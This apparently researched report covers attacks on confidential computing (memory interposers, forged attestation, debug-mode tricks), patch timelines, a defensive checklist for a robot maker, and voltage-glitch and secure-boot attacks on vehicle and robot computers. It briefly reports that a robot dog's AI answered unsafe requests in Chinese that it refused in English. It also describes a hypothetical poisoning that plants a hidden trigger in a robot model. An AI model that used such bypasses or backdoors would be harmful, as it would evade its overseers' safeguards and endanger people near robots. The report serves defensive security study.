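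On AMD, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, while it ran in an SEV-SNP VM. The code was constant-time and ciphertext hiding was on, but neither protects against an interposer. These keys belonged to the software in the VM. The team didn't extract the secure processor's attestation key, so the AMD result is narrower than the Intel one.

### AI workloads outside any protection

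Chuang and colleagues then used the stolen Intel key to attack confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs, without having to break the GPU or steal a key from NVIDIA.

The robot maker relies on measured software in the confidential VM to check the GPU. If the TDX report is forged, that software and the VM may not exist. An attacker can then present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from the machine doing the work.

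The researchers did this with dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running programs in TDX VMs. They tested a service that hosts Jupyter notebooks, which data scientists use to write and run code, and a front end for a large language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection, so the operator could have read every prompt or changed every answer.

The robot maker would lose more than a few prompts, because its key server would receive valid reports for the loader and the GPU and send the model's decryption key to an unprotected computer.

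TEE.fail also demonstrates an attack on BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and uses TDX to prevent its operators from cheating. On a test instance, a malicious operator could extract secret settings and trade ahead of users' transactions without detection. As of October 2025, The Hacker News had found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

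### A write that never arrives

DDRop, demonstrated in September 2026, was the first interposer shown to alter DDR5 memory. It is a small circuit board that works at DDR5's full speed, and someone can fit it in minutes. The earlier TEE.fail attack could only observe memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down so that old laboratory equipment could keep up, which an operator might notice.

De Meulemeester and colleagues found a way to make a memory module discard chosen writes. When a command seems to contain a transmission error, the module discards it and alerts the processor. The interposer, which sits between the processor and the module, causes such an error on purpose and blocks the alert, so the processor carries on as if the module had stored the new value.

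For example, if the interposer drops the write that revokes a robot's access, the old value stays in memory and the robot keeps its access. The attacker can do this without seeing the ciphertext.

The attack doesn't require a bug in the victim's software. It uses ordinary functions that let the hypervisor move protected memory. After one visit to fit the interposer, the attacker can do the rest through software.

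DDRop works against server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, but its most serious results are on TDX. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers call it the first interposer attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system.

### What DDRop achieved on TDX

When the TDX module sets up a new page table for a VM's private memory, it first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps its old contents.

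To prepare for this, the attacker starts their own confidential VM and has it leave chosen data in that page. The processor encrypts the data with this VM's key, which it also uses for the VM's page tables, so it reads the leftover data as valid page-table entries. These entries can point to any physical address in the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time. The attacker's next options depend on which of TDX's two integrity modes the server uses.

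In logical integrity mode, the default, the attacker's VM can overwrite other VMs' memory. The ownership bit on each line doesn't prevent this, because the write comes from a confidential VM. The attacker doesn't have the victim's key, so anything they write decrypts to random-looking data when the module reads it with that key.

As in Fabricked, random data is enough to switch on debug mode. Each time the attacker overwrites the victim's settings, the debug bit has a 50% chance of decrypting to "on", so the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. The attacker then uses the TDX module to read the VM's decrypted memory, restores the original ciphertext of the settings, and leaves the VM running. Its attestation status never changes. If the robot maker's model was in that memory, the company would have no sign that anyone had copied it.

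In cryptographic integrity mode, a line written by the attacker's VM fails the tag check when the processor reads it with the victim's key, so the attacker can't tamper with another VM this way. The researchers demonstrated the debug attack and read a victim's memory only in the default mode.

But the tags don't protect the TDX module's records about a VM from the VM itself. The module stores the launch measurement of the attacker's VM in memory encrypted with that VM's own key. The VM can use the altered page tables to write any measurement there, and the processor computes a correct tag for it. The attacker can start a VM with a backdoor, replace its measurement with that of the robot maker's loader, and get a valid report from the module. This attack works in both modes.

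Cryptographic integrity is worth having if a company is worried about the machine its VM runs on, but it doesn't help if the company's key server might receive an attestation report from someone else's machine.

### Do the guards at a data center help?

Asad and colleagues argue that BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of SEV-SNP's threat model. In their view, the attacks show that anyone who can tamper with a running machine can break its TEE, as the vendors had assumed. This is a reasonable defense of the threat model, but it gives the robot maker no estimate of how likely such tampering is.

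The large cloud providers make physical access difficult. According to the Ritual developer's essay, Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control, and Amazon and Microsoft have similar arrangements. A stranger carrying an interposer would not get near a server. *TEE Anchor* also treats machines in such places as more resistant to physical attack.

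De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways to bypass a data center's physical security. Insiders such as technicians and contractors already have permission to access the racks. An attacker could plant an interposer or a modified module in the supply chain before the server goes into service. A government could compel the provider to grant access to the hardware.

An insider could install the interposer during routine maintenance, but it has to be in place before the robot maker's VM starts, because memory modules normally can't be changed while a server is running. The insider must also control the host's software, and a technician who replaces modules may not have that control. An outsider would have to break into both the building and the hypervisor. The cloud provider already runs both.

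According to the essay, such an attack would be hard to keep quiet, because several people would have to obtain the device, install it and retrieve the data, and any of them could talk. This is a good reason to doubt that a provider with a reputation to lose would spy on a large scale. The argument is weaker for a single theft of something very valuable, or for tampering in the supply chain, where the people who install the server may not know what is in it.

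Legal compulsion reduces the risk for those involved. The essay cites national security letters, which let the US government demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023, but this is weak evidence about interposers, since a demand for records is not an order to modify a server. The essay also suggests that a government could obtain the processors' root keys from Intel or AMD, but calls this speculative.

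The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple in 2025, as saying that the purpose of confidential computing is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". A provider that can't decrypt a VM's memory can't disclose what it contains. Cheap interposers weaken this defense because a provider can no longer say that it has no practical way to get the data. Glaze's other reason, that one whistleblower could do enormous damage to a provider's business, still applies.

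Guards also can't prevent some of these attacks, because the attacker can carry them out on a different server. An attacker who wants to turn on debug mode in the robot maker's VM has to fit an interposer to the server that runs it. But they can forge a report with TEE.fail or DDRop on a server they bought and keep at home, because the report doesn't show where the machine is.

The blockchain networks in the WireTap and TEE.fail studies were especially exposed because many had let anyone with a valid report join. According to the essay, every network that published a response either already had further entry checks or added them. A company that rents from a large provider can have the same weakness without realizing it. The essay notes that a TDX report from Google's cloud proves that the processor is genuine but contains no signature from Google to show that the machine belongs to it. Google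 publishes the firmware files its VMs use, so someone could run them on a computer in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google's data center.

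## How are the flaws fixed, and what can a user do in the meantime?

Intel and AMD can fix most of the known flaws with new microcode or firmware, but a customer who rents a server can't install them. The server's manufacturer and the cloud provider have to act first, which often takes months. In the meantime, the customer can refuse machines that lack the fix and limit what an attacker would gain from one that goes undetected.

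### The path of a fix

AMD usually collects its fixes in a Platform Initialization package, which can contain new microcode, new firmware for the secure processor (PSP) and new startup code. It sends the package to server makers, who each build it into a BIOS update for their own motherboards. The cloud provider then installs the update and restarts the machine. Some flaws need a further step. Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a server maker's list of fixes, includes one for third-generation EPYC processors that requires an operating system update as well as new firmware.

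Providers can sometimes install microcode without waiting for a BIOS update. AMD released the microcode that fixes StackWarp on July 14, 2025, but did not release the full package for fourth-generation EPYC processors until December 15.

The customer also needs to be able to check that the fix is installed. Researchers at Google found that AMD's processors did not properly check the signatures on microcode, so a malicious host could load its own microcode. AMD fixed this with new microcode, but some machines also needed new PSP firmware before their attestation reports could show the fix. AMD says a confidential VM can check for the fix once the provider has updated the BIOS and restarted the machine.

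Customers can verify most fixes by checking for a higher version number. To protect against Fabricked, AMD tells customers to require at least SEV firmware version 29 on third-generation EPYC processors, 28 on the fourth generation and 5 on the fifth. The PSP derives a new signing key for each version, and AMD certifies the key. Even after a fix is released, the robot maker's key server will keep sending the model's decryption key to unpatched machines until the robot maker raises the server's minimum version.

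The minimum microcode version can differ even within one generation. To rule out StackWarp, the version in the report must be at least 56 on a standard fourth-generation chip (code-named Genoa), 51 on the Genoa-X variant and 1B on the Bergamo variant, all in hexadecimal. A key server that required only 1B on every fourth-generation chip could accept a standard Genoa chip without the fix.

Some fixes appear in the report as a single bit instead of a version number. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the PSP. AMD fixed it even though physical attacks are outside its threat model, and bit 5 of a field in the report shows that the fix is present. A bit is weaker evidence than a version number because it doesn't change the signing key. An attacker who controlled outdated firmware with the same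 version number could set the bit falsely, so the robot maker should check both the bit and the version number.

New keys are necessary if an attacker may have stolen the old ones. Intel replaced its attestation keys after Foreshadow and ÆPIC Leak because a patch would not have stopped an attacker from signing reports with a stolen key. The robot maker also has to replace its own secrets. If a vulnerable machine held the key to its stored training data, the company should re-encrypt the data with a new key and delete the old copies, though this won't protect anything an attacker has already read.

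### How long it takes

Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD on August 3, 2025. AMD sent the first packages to server makers almost four months later, on November 26, and made the flaw public on April 14, 2026. AMD says the same packages for fourth- and fifth-generation processors also fixed Staleus, which stayed confidential until June.

| Flaw | Fix sent to server makers | Made public | Fix for embedded chips |
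|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | April 14, 2026 | January and February 2026; one family due in April |
| Staleus | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | June 9, 2026 | February to April 2026 |
| Skyfall | Microcode dated August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for November | November 2026 | Later |
| Mior | PSP firmware dated August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for December | November 2026 | Later |

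The dates for Skyfall and Mior come from The Hacker News. A customer can't tell from the second column when a particular cloud provider installed a fix. Fixes for embedded chips, which manufacturers build into equipment other than ordinary servers, often arrive later. When RMPocalypse became public in October 2025, AMD still planned to release the fix for one embedded family the following month (The Hacker News, 2025).

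Companies normally keep a flaw confidential until a fix is ready, so that attackers can't use it first. This works less well for TEEs because, as Schlüter and colleagues point out, cloud providers have to hear about a flaw before their customers do, and the provider may be the attacker. For more than four months, server makers had packages that fixed Fabricked while customers had no public warning. A dishonest provider could have compared the old and new firmware to find the flaw, then left some machines unpatched.

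With Mior, customers learned of the flaw before the full update arrived. Disclosing it early gives other attackers useful information, but it also lets the robot maker move its most valuable work to other machines in the meantime.

Customers have to install part of some fixes themselves. In November 2026, Google told customers with VMs on fifth-generation EPYC processors to install an operating system patch against three flaws related to the one behind Skyfall. Google also had to change the processor information that each VM receives, so that the patched operating system would turn on its protection. Customers then had to stop the VM completely and start it again, because rebooting the guest operating system wasn't enough. The Hacker News noted that Google did not explain how customers could tell when the change had reached their VM. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had by then fixed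 the newest flaw only in its unstable development branch.

Keeping up with patches is a lot of work. In November 2026, Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories covering over 200 vulnerabilities, according to *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026). Most were unrelated to TEEs, but they included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and some fixes were pending or unavailable.

### What an update can't fix

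The table sorts the main weaknesses by what it takes to stop them. "New hardware" means no update can fully repair the processors already in use.

| Remedy | Weaknesses | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Plundervolt, CacheWarp, StackWarp, Heckler, WeSee, BadRAM, RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus, Skyfall, Mior | Require fixed versions and update the VM's operating system |
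| Setting | Ciphertext visible to the host; PowerHooK; DDRop's debug attack on TDX | Choose machines with the right settings and check them where attestation allows |
| Careful programming | Page faults, single-stepping, cache timing, relayed attestation reports | Use constant-time cryptographic code and protocols that bind the report to the connection |
| New hardware | WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail, DDRop's forged measurements; the exposed root seed in Milan processors | Avoid the affected machines or trust whoever has physical access to them |

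The last row is the most serious for a company that needs protection from the owner of the building. The third row will stay as it is unless the vendors change their policy. In May 2026, AMD responded to the TDXRay research by again recommending constant-time algorithms, and said the paper revealed no new vulnerabilities in its products.

### What better hardware would cost

Stopping interposer attacks would require counters like those in the original SGX. The original SGX kept its counters in a tree that took up too much memory for a large server, but academics have designed flatter trees that should need much less.

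A terabyte of memory contains 2³⁴ 64-byte lines of data. If each 64-byte line of the tree holds 128 counters, the lowest level needs 2²⁷ lines, or 8 GB. The next two levels need 64 MB and 512 KB. The level above those needs only 4 KB and would fit on the chip, as the top of the original tree did. The authentication tags for the data could go in the memory's error-correction bits, where TDX already puts its 28-bit tags. The scheme would use less than 1% of the memory.

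Reading a line would then require at most four fetches, one for the data and three for counters, compared with eleven for the original design at this size. But 128 counters in a 64-byte line get at most four bits each. A four-bit counter starts again after 16 writes, and reusing a counter value would make old ciphertext valid again. Each line of counters would therefore also need a larger counter that all 128 share. Whenever a small counter ran out, the processor would have to increase the shared one and re-encrypt all 128 lines of data (8 KB).

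These figures are estimates of size and traffic, not measurements of speed. A large AI model reads memory constantly, so the extra fetches could slow it more than the original engine slowed Gueron's test program.

AMD might be able to block one common step in these attacks with much less overhead. Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior all enable debug mode through a VM's guest context page, and Schlüter and colleagues note that the PSP does not check this page's integrity. In principle, the PSP could keep a 16-byte tag for each of these pages in its internal memory, which would take 8 KB for 500 VMs. It would then detect a changed or outdated page before decrypting anything for the host. This would not protect the VM's ordinary memory from a host that controlled the reverse map table (RMP).

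### What formal verification has proved

Testing can find mistakes in a design but can't show that there are none. In formal verification, researchers describe the design mathematically and have a program check whether any sequence of allowed actions breaks a rule. Weerasena and colleagues, one of whom works at AMD, did this for SEV, SEV-ES and SEV-SNP with a model of about 1,360 lines.

One of their checks tests whether an attacker can access a VM's page of memory. The model assigns the page to VM number 42 and leaves the attacker's number unknown. A program called a solver then searches for any number other than 42 that would give access to the page. It finds none, and this result covers every possible attacker in the model.

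All 14 confidentiality rules and all 7 integrity rules held. One rule is that a VM must not skip a stage of its launch. Another is that a page's version can only move forward, which prevents old data from being restored. The model was also checked against two availability rules. In the model, the hypervisor can always regain control from a VM, but a VM is not guaranteed to ever make progress.

The proofs apply to the model, and the published attacks violate its assumptions. Weerasena and colleagues assume that a trusted cloud provider has already set up the platform correctly, including the secure processor. They argue that this is reasonable because setup is rare and requires high privileges. But AMD's threat model includes a hostile host during setup, and RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior all corrupt the RMP at that stage. The rule about page ownership can therefore hold in the model even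 when the real table contains entries the attacker chose.

The model also leaves out much of the processor's internal behavior, including the kind that CacheWarp, StackWarp, Skyfall, Staleus and BreakFAST exploited. It assumes that the attacker cannot directly modify a VM's protected state, but someone with an interposer may be able to do so.

The proofs still make it less likely that AMD's commands and page rules contradict each other, and engineers can run the checks again when they change the design. But they don't show a customer that a particular server is secure. To cover the known attacks, a model would have to include startup, the caches and the internal network, and AMD has not published full documentation of that network.

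### A checklist for the robot maker

Before its key server sends the model's decryption key to a rented machine, the robot maker can work through eight points.

1. Set a minimum version for each type of chip, and raise it when AMD or Intel publishes a fix. For secrets as valuable as the model, reject Milan processors completely, because an attacker with a Milan chip's root seed can sign for any version. In early December 2026, the company should also ask its provider in writing whether its AMD machines have the full Mior update.

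2. Reject any VM that allows debug mode, and forbid live migration unless the company needs it. This check is necessary but not sufficient, since several attacks turn on debug mode after attestation. The version check has to rule those out.

3. On TDX, choose machines with cryptographic integrity, which blocks DDRop's debug attack but not forged reports from other machines.

4. On AMD processors that support it, require ciphertext hiding, which works against the host's software but not against an interposer.

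5. Consider turning off hyperthreading. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) advises operators to do this temporarily for confidential VMs that have particularly high integrity requirements, and to install the available updates. Once the fix for StackWarp is in place, the case for it is weaker, but it still removes one way for the host to interfere with a VM or observe it. The cost is some computing capacity.

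6. Ask for evidence of where the machine is. The company can accept only chips on a list from its provider, or only reports signed with the provider's own key, and it should check an ordinary certificate for the connection as well. These measures make it much harder to use a server in someone's garage. They don't protect against the provider itself.

7. Keep the software in the VM small and up to date. The loader needs a network connection, a cryptographic library and little else. Every additional service is more code that could contain a bug, and more behavior for the host to observe.

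8. Limit what one stolen key can open. Each VM should get its own short-lived credentials and only the data it needs. The model itself is hard to divide, because a VM that runs it has to decrypt all of it. But the key that signs software updates for the robots doesn't have to be on a rented server at all, and the company can keep it in a tamper-resistant module on its own premises. An attacker who broke into the VM could then steal the model, which would be expensive, but could not sign a malicious update for every robot. The key server should also record each release. If the company has started ten VMs and the server has sent out eleven keys, someone may have used a forged report. A careful attacker could hide this by stopping one of the real VMs before it asked for its key, so the company should also investigate any VM that fails to start.

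## Which of these weaknesses do robots and vehicles inherit?

Few robots and vehicles have SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP on board, so most of the attacks described so far would not work on the machine itself. But robots and vehicles can still be exposed to related weaknesses in three ways. First, an attack on a confidential VM that trains, updates or steers a robot can also affect the robot. Second, the TEE on the robot's own chip may have the same design compromises as a server's. Third, an owner, thief or repairer can have physical access to the robot for days.

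### The processors on board

NVIDIA's Jetson family of small computers for robots and other devices uses processors with Arm cores, so its TEE is Arm TrustZone. wolfSSL's *Bare-Metal Secure Boot on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin with wolfBoot* describes how the Orin generation runs a series of signed programs, including Arm's Trusted Firmware, before the ordinary bootloader. A user's error message in *Nvidia Orin AGX 64 GB not booting anymore* also includes the name of a component built for OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for TrustZone's secure world.

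The signed programs are part of secure boot, in which a chip starts only software that carries an approved signature. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* manual, code in the chip's permanent memory checks the next program using keys stored in fuses. Unlike remote attestation, secure boot gives a distant company no evidence of what is running.

NVIDIA's DRIVE computers for cars use the same families of chips as Jetson. Qualcomm's processors for robots and cars also have Arm cores, and Qualcomm builds its TEE on TrustZone. Robots with Intel Core processors have SGX only if the processor is an older one.

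AMD puts its secure processor (PSP) in ordinary chips as well as server chips, but *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) lists SEV among the PSP's tasks only on EPYC servers. Some large machines may use embedded EPYC chips, which support SEV-SNP and often receive fixes late.

| Computer | Main processor | Protection on board |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Jetson and DRIVE (Orin) | Arm cores | TrustZone, secure boot |
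| Qualcomm robot and vehicle chips | Arm cores | TrustZone, secure boot |
| Tesla Autopilot, hardware 3 and 4 | Tesla's own chips with Arm cores | Secure boot, separate security core |
| Tesla infotainment computer tested in 2023 | AMD Zen 1 | PSP with secure boot; no SEV |
| Recent Intel Core processors | Intel cores | No SGX or TDX |
| Unitree Go2 robot dog | Rockchip processor with Arm cores, plus NVIDIA Orin NX | No enforced secure boot on the Rockchip board |

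TrustZone usually protects much less of a robot's software than a confidential VM would. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, describes its role as isolating sensitive operations such as managing cryptographic keys. The survey also notes that a robot's model weights typically load after secure boot and therefore need a separate check. The model would normally run under the ordinary operating system, so anyone who took over that system could read or change the model.

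Moving the model into the secure world would not be a simple solution. Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023) warn in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* that a TEE with too much software in it has as many openings for attackers as the system it was meant to be separate from.

Customers may also find it hard to judge how good the protection is. Steve.Hildebrandt, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum, asked for documents showing that the first check in secure boot follows best practices or a compliance framework. The reply was that NVIDIA's public documentation describes the boot process, but that no public document maps this check to a framework or certification.

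### Attacks through the cloud

A robot maker that uses confidential VMs inherits all the weaknesses of server TEEs, because the VMs run on the same hardware. How those weaknesses affect the robots depends on what the VMs do.

If the VM trains the model, a malicious host could turn on debug mode with an attack such as Fabricked and change the weights in memory. The company might then sign the altered model and send it to every robot. The signature would be valid, so each robot would install the update. Keeping the signing key in a tamper-resistant module on the company's premises wouldn't prevent this, because the company would be using the key to sign the altered model.

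Feng and colleagues describe a similar chain of events, in which poisoned training data or a compromised update channel plants a hidden behavior in a robot's model. The behavior appears only when the robot encounters a particular scene, perhaps long after the attack. They use this hypothetical example to illustrate how damage spreads.

If the VM steers the robot directly, an attacker can interfere with the robot without changing the model. A forged attestation report could make the robot accept commands from the attacker's machine, if the robot relies on the report to identify the server. The host could also stop the VM.

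None of the studies of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP described above examined how an attack would affect a working robot. Whether an attack would reach a robot also depends on the company's other checks, such as testing each new model before release.

### Weaknesses in the design of on-board TEEs

Abela and colleagues trace attacks on SGX, TrustZone and AMD's SVM (a virtualization feature older than SEV) to the decision to run trusted and untrusted code on the same processor. Switching between the two is fast, but they share caches and other internal parts, which can leak information. A separate security chip avoids this sharing but is slower to use.

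Abela and colleagues wrote with robots in mind but had not yet tested their system on one. They took their measurements from a chat program on a rented server. The argument about shared hardware is still sound, because malicious software on a robot could use the shared caches to observe the secure world much as a malicious host observes an enclave.

Other server attacks don't transfer as easily. TrustZone's secure world manages its own page tables, so the ordinary operating system can't track its memory accesses by causing page faults, as a host can with an enclave. TrustZone also lacks the reverse map table that RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior corrupt.

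Attacks on deterministic encryption may not apply either, because TrustZone itself doesn't encrypt memory. A chip's maker can add encryption, but without it, someone who tapped the memory wires would see the unencrypted data. Many robot computers have memory chips soldered to the board, so a plug-in memory interposer wouldn't fit, but an attacker with enough time could find another way to connect to the wires.

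The inherited weakness with the best evidence is in the first code a chip runs. Server and robot processors both keep this code in permanent memory, where no update can replace it. If an attacker can make it accept software it should reject, none of the later checks can be trusted.

### How a voltage attack works

Secure boot checks a program's signature before running it. If the signature is wrong, the processor jumps to code that stops the machine. A very short drop in voltage at the right moment can make the processor skip that jump, so the machine starts software it should have rejected.

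Locking the voltage control, which stopped Plundervolt, would not help here, because someone with the board on a workbench can change the voltage from outside the chip. Most attempts fail, but the attacker can restart the machine and try again.

MITRE's *Hardware Fault Injection* lists fault injection as a known exploitable weakness of embedded devices, the small computers built into other equipment. It says attackers need physical access and usually a lot of testing to find the right timing. Gaining that access and doing that testing are much easier with a robot than with a rented server.

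### AMD's secure processor

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes an attack on the PSP in EPYC server chips. The PSP's permanent code loads a public key from a separate flash chip and compares the key's hash with a stored value. If they match, the PSP uses the key to check the rest of its firmware. The researchers put their own key on the flash chip and lowered the voltage during the comparison, which sometimes made the PSP accept the key.

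The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, the three generations that supported SEV at the time. The microcontroller and flash programmer together cost about $42. The researchers took less than four hours to prepare a Zen 3 machine, and the attack then took an average of 46.5 minutes to succeed.

On a Zen 2 machine, they installed firmware that ignored a VM's ban on debug mode, so the host could decrypt its memory. On Zen 3, they extracted the secret from which the PSP derives its attestation keys and could then compute the key for any firmware version. Shen and Qin later extracted the root seed from a chip of the same generation using only software.

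Buhren and Krachenfels proposed that future chips derive the attestation key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker can give malicious firmware any version number, but can't give it the same hash as AMD's firmware. Any keys the malicious firmware extracted couldn't be used to imitate a genuine machine.

The proposal's drawbacks are that every firmware update would change the key, even one unrelated to security, and that a chip could no longer produce keys for older versions, which SEV-SNP allows. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement. Their tests don't show whether the later Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips have the same weakness.

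### Tesla's infotainment computer

Two years later, Werling and colleagues used the same kind of attack on the AMD computer that runs the infotainment system in a Tesla. That computer has a Zen 1 processor with a PSP but doesn't use SEV. The car therefore inherited the weakness in the PSP's startup code but none of the weaknesses specific to confidential VMs.

The attacker in this case is the car's owner. Tesla sells some features that are built into the car but locked until the customer pays. After taking over the infotainment computer, the researchers could change the setting for the heated rear seats. Tesla told them that from software release 2022.44 this setting needed a valid signature, so an owner would also have to find a flaw in the gateway, a separate computer that stores the car's settings.

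The researchers also extracted the credentials that the car uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers and the encryption keys for the user's data, which can include contacts, places visited and Wi-Fi passwords. The PSP was supposed to protect the keys with a firmware TPM, a program that stores secrets and releases them only under set conditions. A thief could use the same attack to read the previous owner's data.

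In cur.at's *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Theft of In-Car Paid Features*, Werling says the attack requires some background in electronics, a soldering iron and about $100 of additional hardware. The attacker loses control of the computer when it restarts, and Tesla was "relieved" that a single attack did not last longer. But changed settings survive a restart, and the researchers noted that adding a small circuit could make the attack easier to repeat. Tesla did not comment to the researchers on the stolen credentials.

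### The computers that drive the car

Similar attacks also work on computers that control driving. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) studied NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip that Tesla used in an earlier version of its Autopilot driver-assistance system and Mercedes-Benz used for infotainment.

The Tegra X2 contains a hidden loader that NVIDIA uses for testing. It runs code without checking a signature, so fuses turn it off before the chip goes on sale. Bittner and colleagues used a voltage drop to make the chip ignore the fuse setting and start the loader. They needed about eight hours for the first two successes. Once they knew the right timing, the attack usually took less than two seconds.

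They could then run their own code with the chip's highest privileges and extract the keys that decrypt later startup programs. A small device hidden in the car could repeat the attack every time the computer started, with little noticeable delay. A dishonest repairer could install one. According to the paper, altered firmware could change how a car reacts to people in its path, but the researchers tested a development board and did not alter a car's driving.

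Tesla replaced the NVIDIA chips with its own in 2019. At a conference in December 2023, researchers reported that they had gained full control of this newer Autopilot computer through a voltage attack. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the summary of their talk, calls the system's code and data well protected, but adds that this protection also keeps outsiders from getting camera recordings that might help them investigate crashes.

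Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, then attacked the next version, hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023. They found no new countermeasures, although they had to remove more components from the board. In 60,083 attempts they succeeded 292 times, or about once in 206. The equipment made about 33 attempts per second, so a success took roughly six seconds on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success within 30 seconds would be

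1 − (1 − 1/206)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

These figures come from a single chip, and other chips may need different settings. They also exclude the time needed to remove and prepare the computer.

Autopilot is particularly relevant to the robot maker because Tesla tries to keep its model secret even from the car's owner. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected part of its neural-network processor's memory. One of the chip's smaller processors keeps the decryption key in its own memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues extracted that key, along with the key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers.

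The chip's root keys appeared to be safe because the encryption hardware keeps them in key slots, which software can use but not read. An attacker who controls the software can still use the keys through that hardware, but can't copy them to another machine. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend storing keys this way whenever possible.

Key slots would help the robot maker protect each robot's identity, but they would be less helpful for protecting the model. Every robot has a copy of the same weights, so a thief needs to break only one, even if each robot has a different decryption key.

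### What has changed since these attacks

The attacks on the Tegra X2 and AMD's Zen 1 target old hardware, and new robots will normally have newer chips. But cars and industrial robots, and the chips inside them, stay in use for many years.

NVIDIA confirmed the Tegra X2 findings and told Bittner and colleagues that all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. The researchers did not test a newer chip, but the claim is plausible because they found defenses against such attacks in leaked source code for a revised version of the older X1. For chips already in use, NVIDIA suggested making the voltage wiring harder to reach, for example by covering it with resistant epoxy or metal shielding. This slows an attacker down, but someone who owns the board could move the chip to another board.

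Newer chips can also have weaknesses that attackers can exploit without changing the voltage. ONEKEY's *Security Advisory Secure Boot Bypass on NVIDIA Jetson for Linux* describes a flaw in the small temporary system that Linux uses while it starts. Someone with physical access could insert commands and bypass secure boot on Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor computers. NVIDIA could fix this flaw with an update because it was in replaceable software, and ONEKEY lists versions 35.6.5, 36.5.2 and 39.2.1 as fixed. The robot maker would still have to install the update on robots that customers may rarely connect to the internet.

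### The Unitree Go2

Attackers may not need to break secure boot or a TEE. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports ten flaws in the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot popular with universities and hobbyists, and none of them required an attack on a TEE to exploit.

Three of the flaws affect the Bluetooth connection between the robot and its owner's phone. The phone app contains an encryption key that is the same for every Go2, so anyone who extracts it can imitate the app, predict the app's opening message and decrypt the owner's Wi-Fi password. The app also accepts any security certificate, which lets an attacker on the network pose as Unitree's servers.

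Anyone on the same network as the robot can log in with a trivial default password and get full access to its Linux system. Another app on the owner's phone can send the robot forged movement commands. Weak checks in Unitree's cloud service let attackers claim a robot as their own or remove its rightful owner. The robot's conversational AI gave unsafe responses in Chinese to requests it refused in English.

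Exploiting the tenth flaw requires a USB cable. The main board did not enforce secure boot, so the researchers could copy its entire firmware and write to its storage. An attacker could install modified software that would survive a restart, which a single voltage attack on the Tesla did not achieve.

Better use of security hardware would have prevented some of these problems. Secure boot could have rejected modified firmware. Each robot could have had its own key, stored in protected hardware, instead of relying on the shared key in the app. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of design. But a TEE would not have changed the default password or made the AI's responses consistent.

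The researchers argue that the flaws reflect problems across the robotics industry. This may be true, but they tested only one product, which they chose partly because it was affordable and open enough to study. Werling and colleagues praised the design of secure boot on Tesla's infotainment computer, but still broke it by attacking the voltage. Voltage attacks are a serious concern for a manufacturer that has already fixed problems like those in the Go2, but probably a low priority for one that hasn't.

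The table shows which weaknesses carry over to robots and vehicles. "Strong" evidence means that researchers have demonstrated the weakness on hardware that robots or vehicles use, or that the TEE's makers acknowledge it.

| Weakness | Route | Does it carry over? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious host reads or changes a confidential VM | Cloud | Yes, if a VM trains, updates or steers the robot | Strong for servers; no demonstration that continued into a robot |
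| Forged or relayed attestation reports | Cloud | Yes, if the robot or the company's key server relies on them | Strong for servers; no demonstration with a robot |
| Host stops the program | Cloud | Yes, if the robot depends on the server | Strong: Intel and AMD both exclude availability |
| Leaks through shared caches | Cloud and shared design | Yes, in principle | Strong for servers; moderate for TrustZone; no test on a robot |
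| Page-fault tracking and corruption of AMD's reverse map table | Cloud | Only through servers, or on the few machines with embedded EPYC chips | Strong for servers; the limit follows from TrustZone's design |
| Repeated patterns in encrypted memory | Cloud | Through servers; on board, memory may not be encrypted at all | Strong for servers; weak for robots |
| Voltage attacks on permanent startup code | Shared design and possession | Yes | Strong: Tesla infotainment, Tesla Autopilot and Tegra X2; newer NVIDIA chips reportedly have defenses |
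| Theft of keys after a successful attack | Possession | Yes, unless the keys stay in hardware that software can't read | Strong: Tesla infotainment and Autopilot |
| Flaws in replaceable startup software | Possession | Yes, until someone installs the fix | Moderate: one advisory for Jetson, with fixed versions |

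## What would a flawless TEE leave unprotected in a robot?

If the robot maker's machine had a TEE with none of the flaws described so far, the TEE would keep the control model secret and unaltered while it ran, and could prove to the company which model was running. It would not ensure that the camera images are genuine, the motors receive the right commands, the program runs on time, or the model makes safe decisions.

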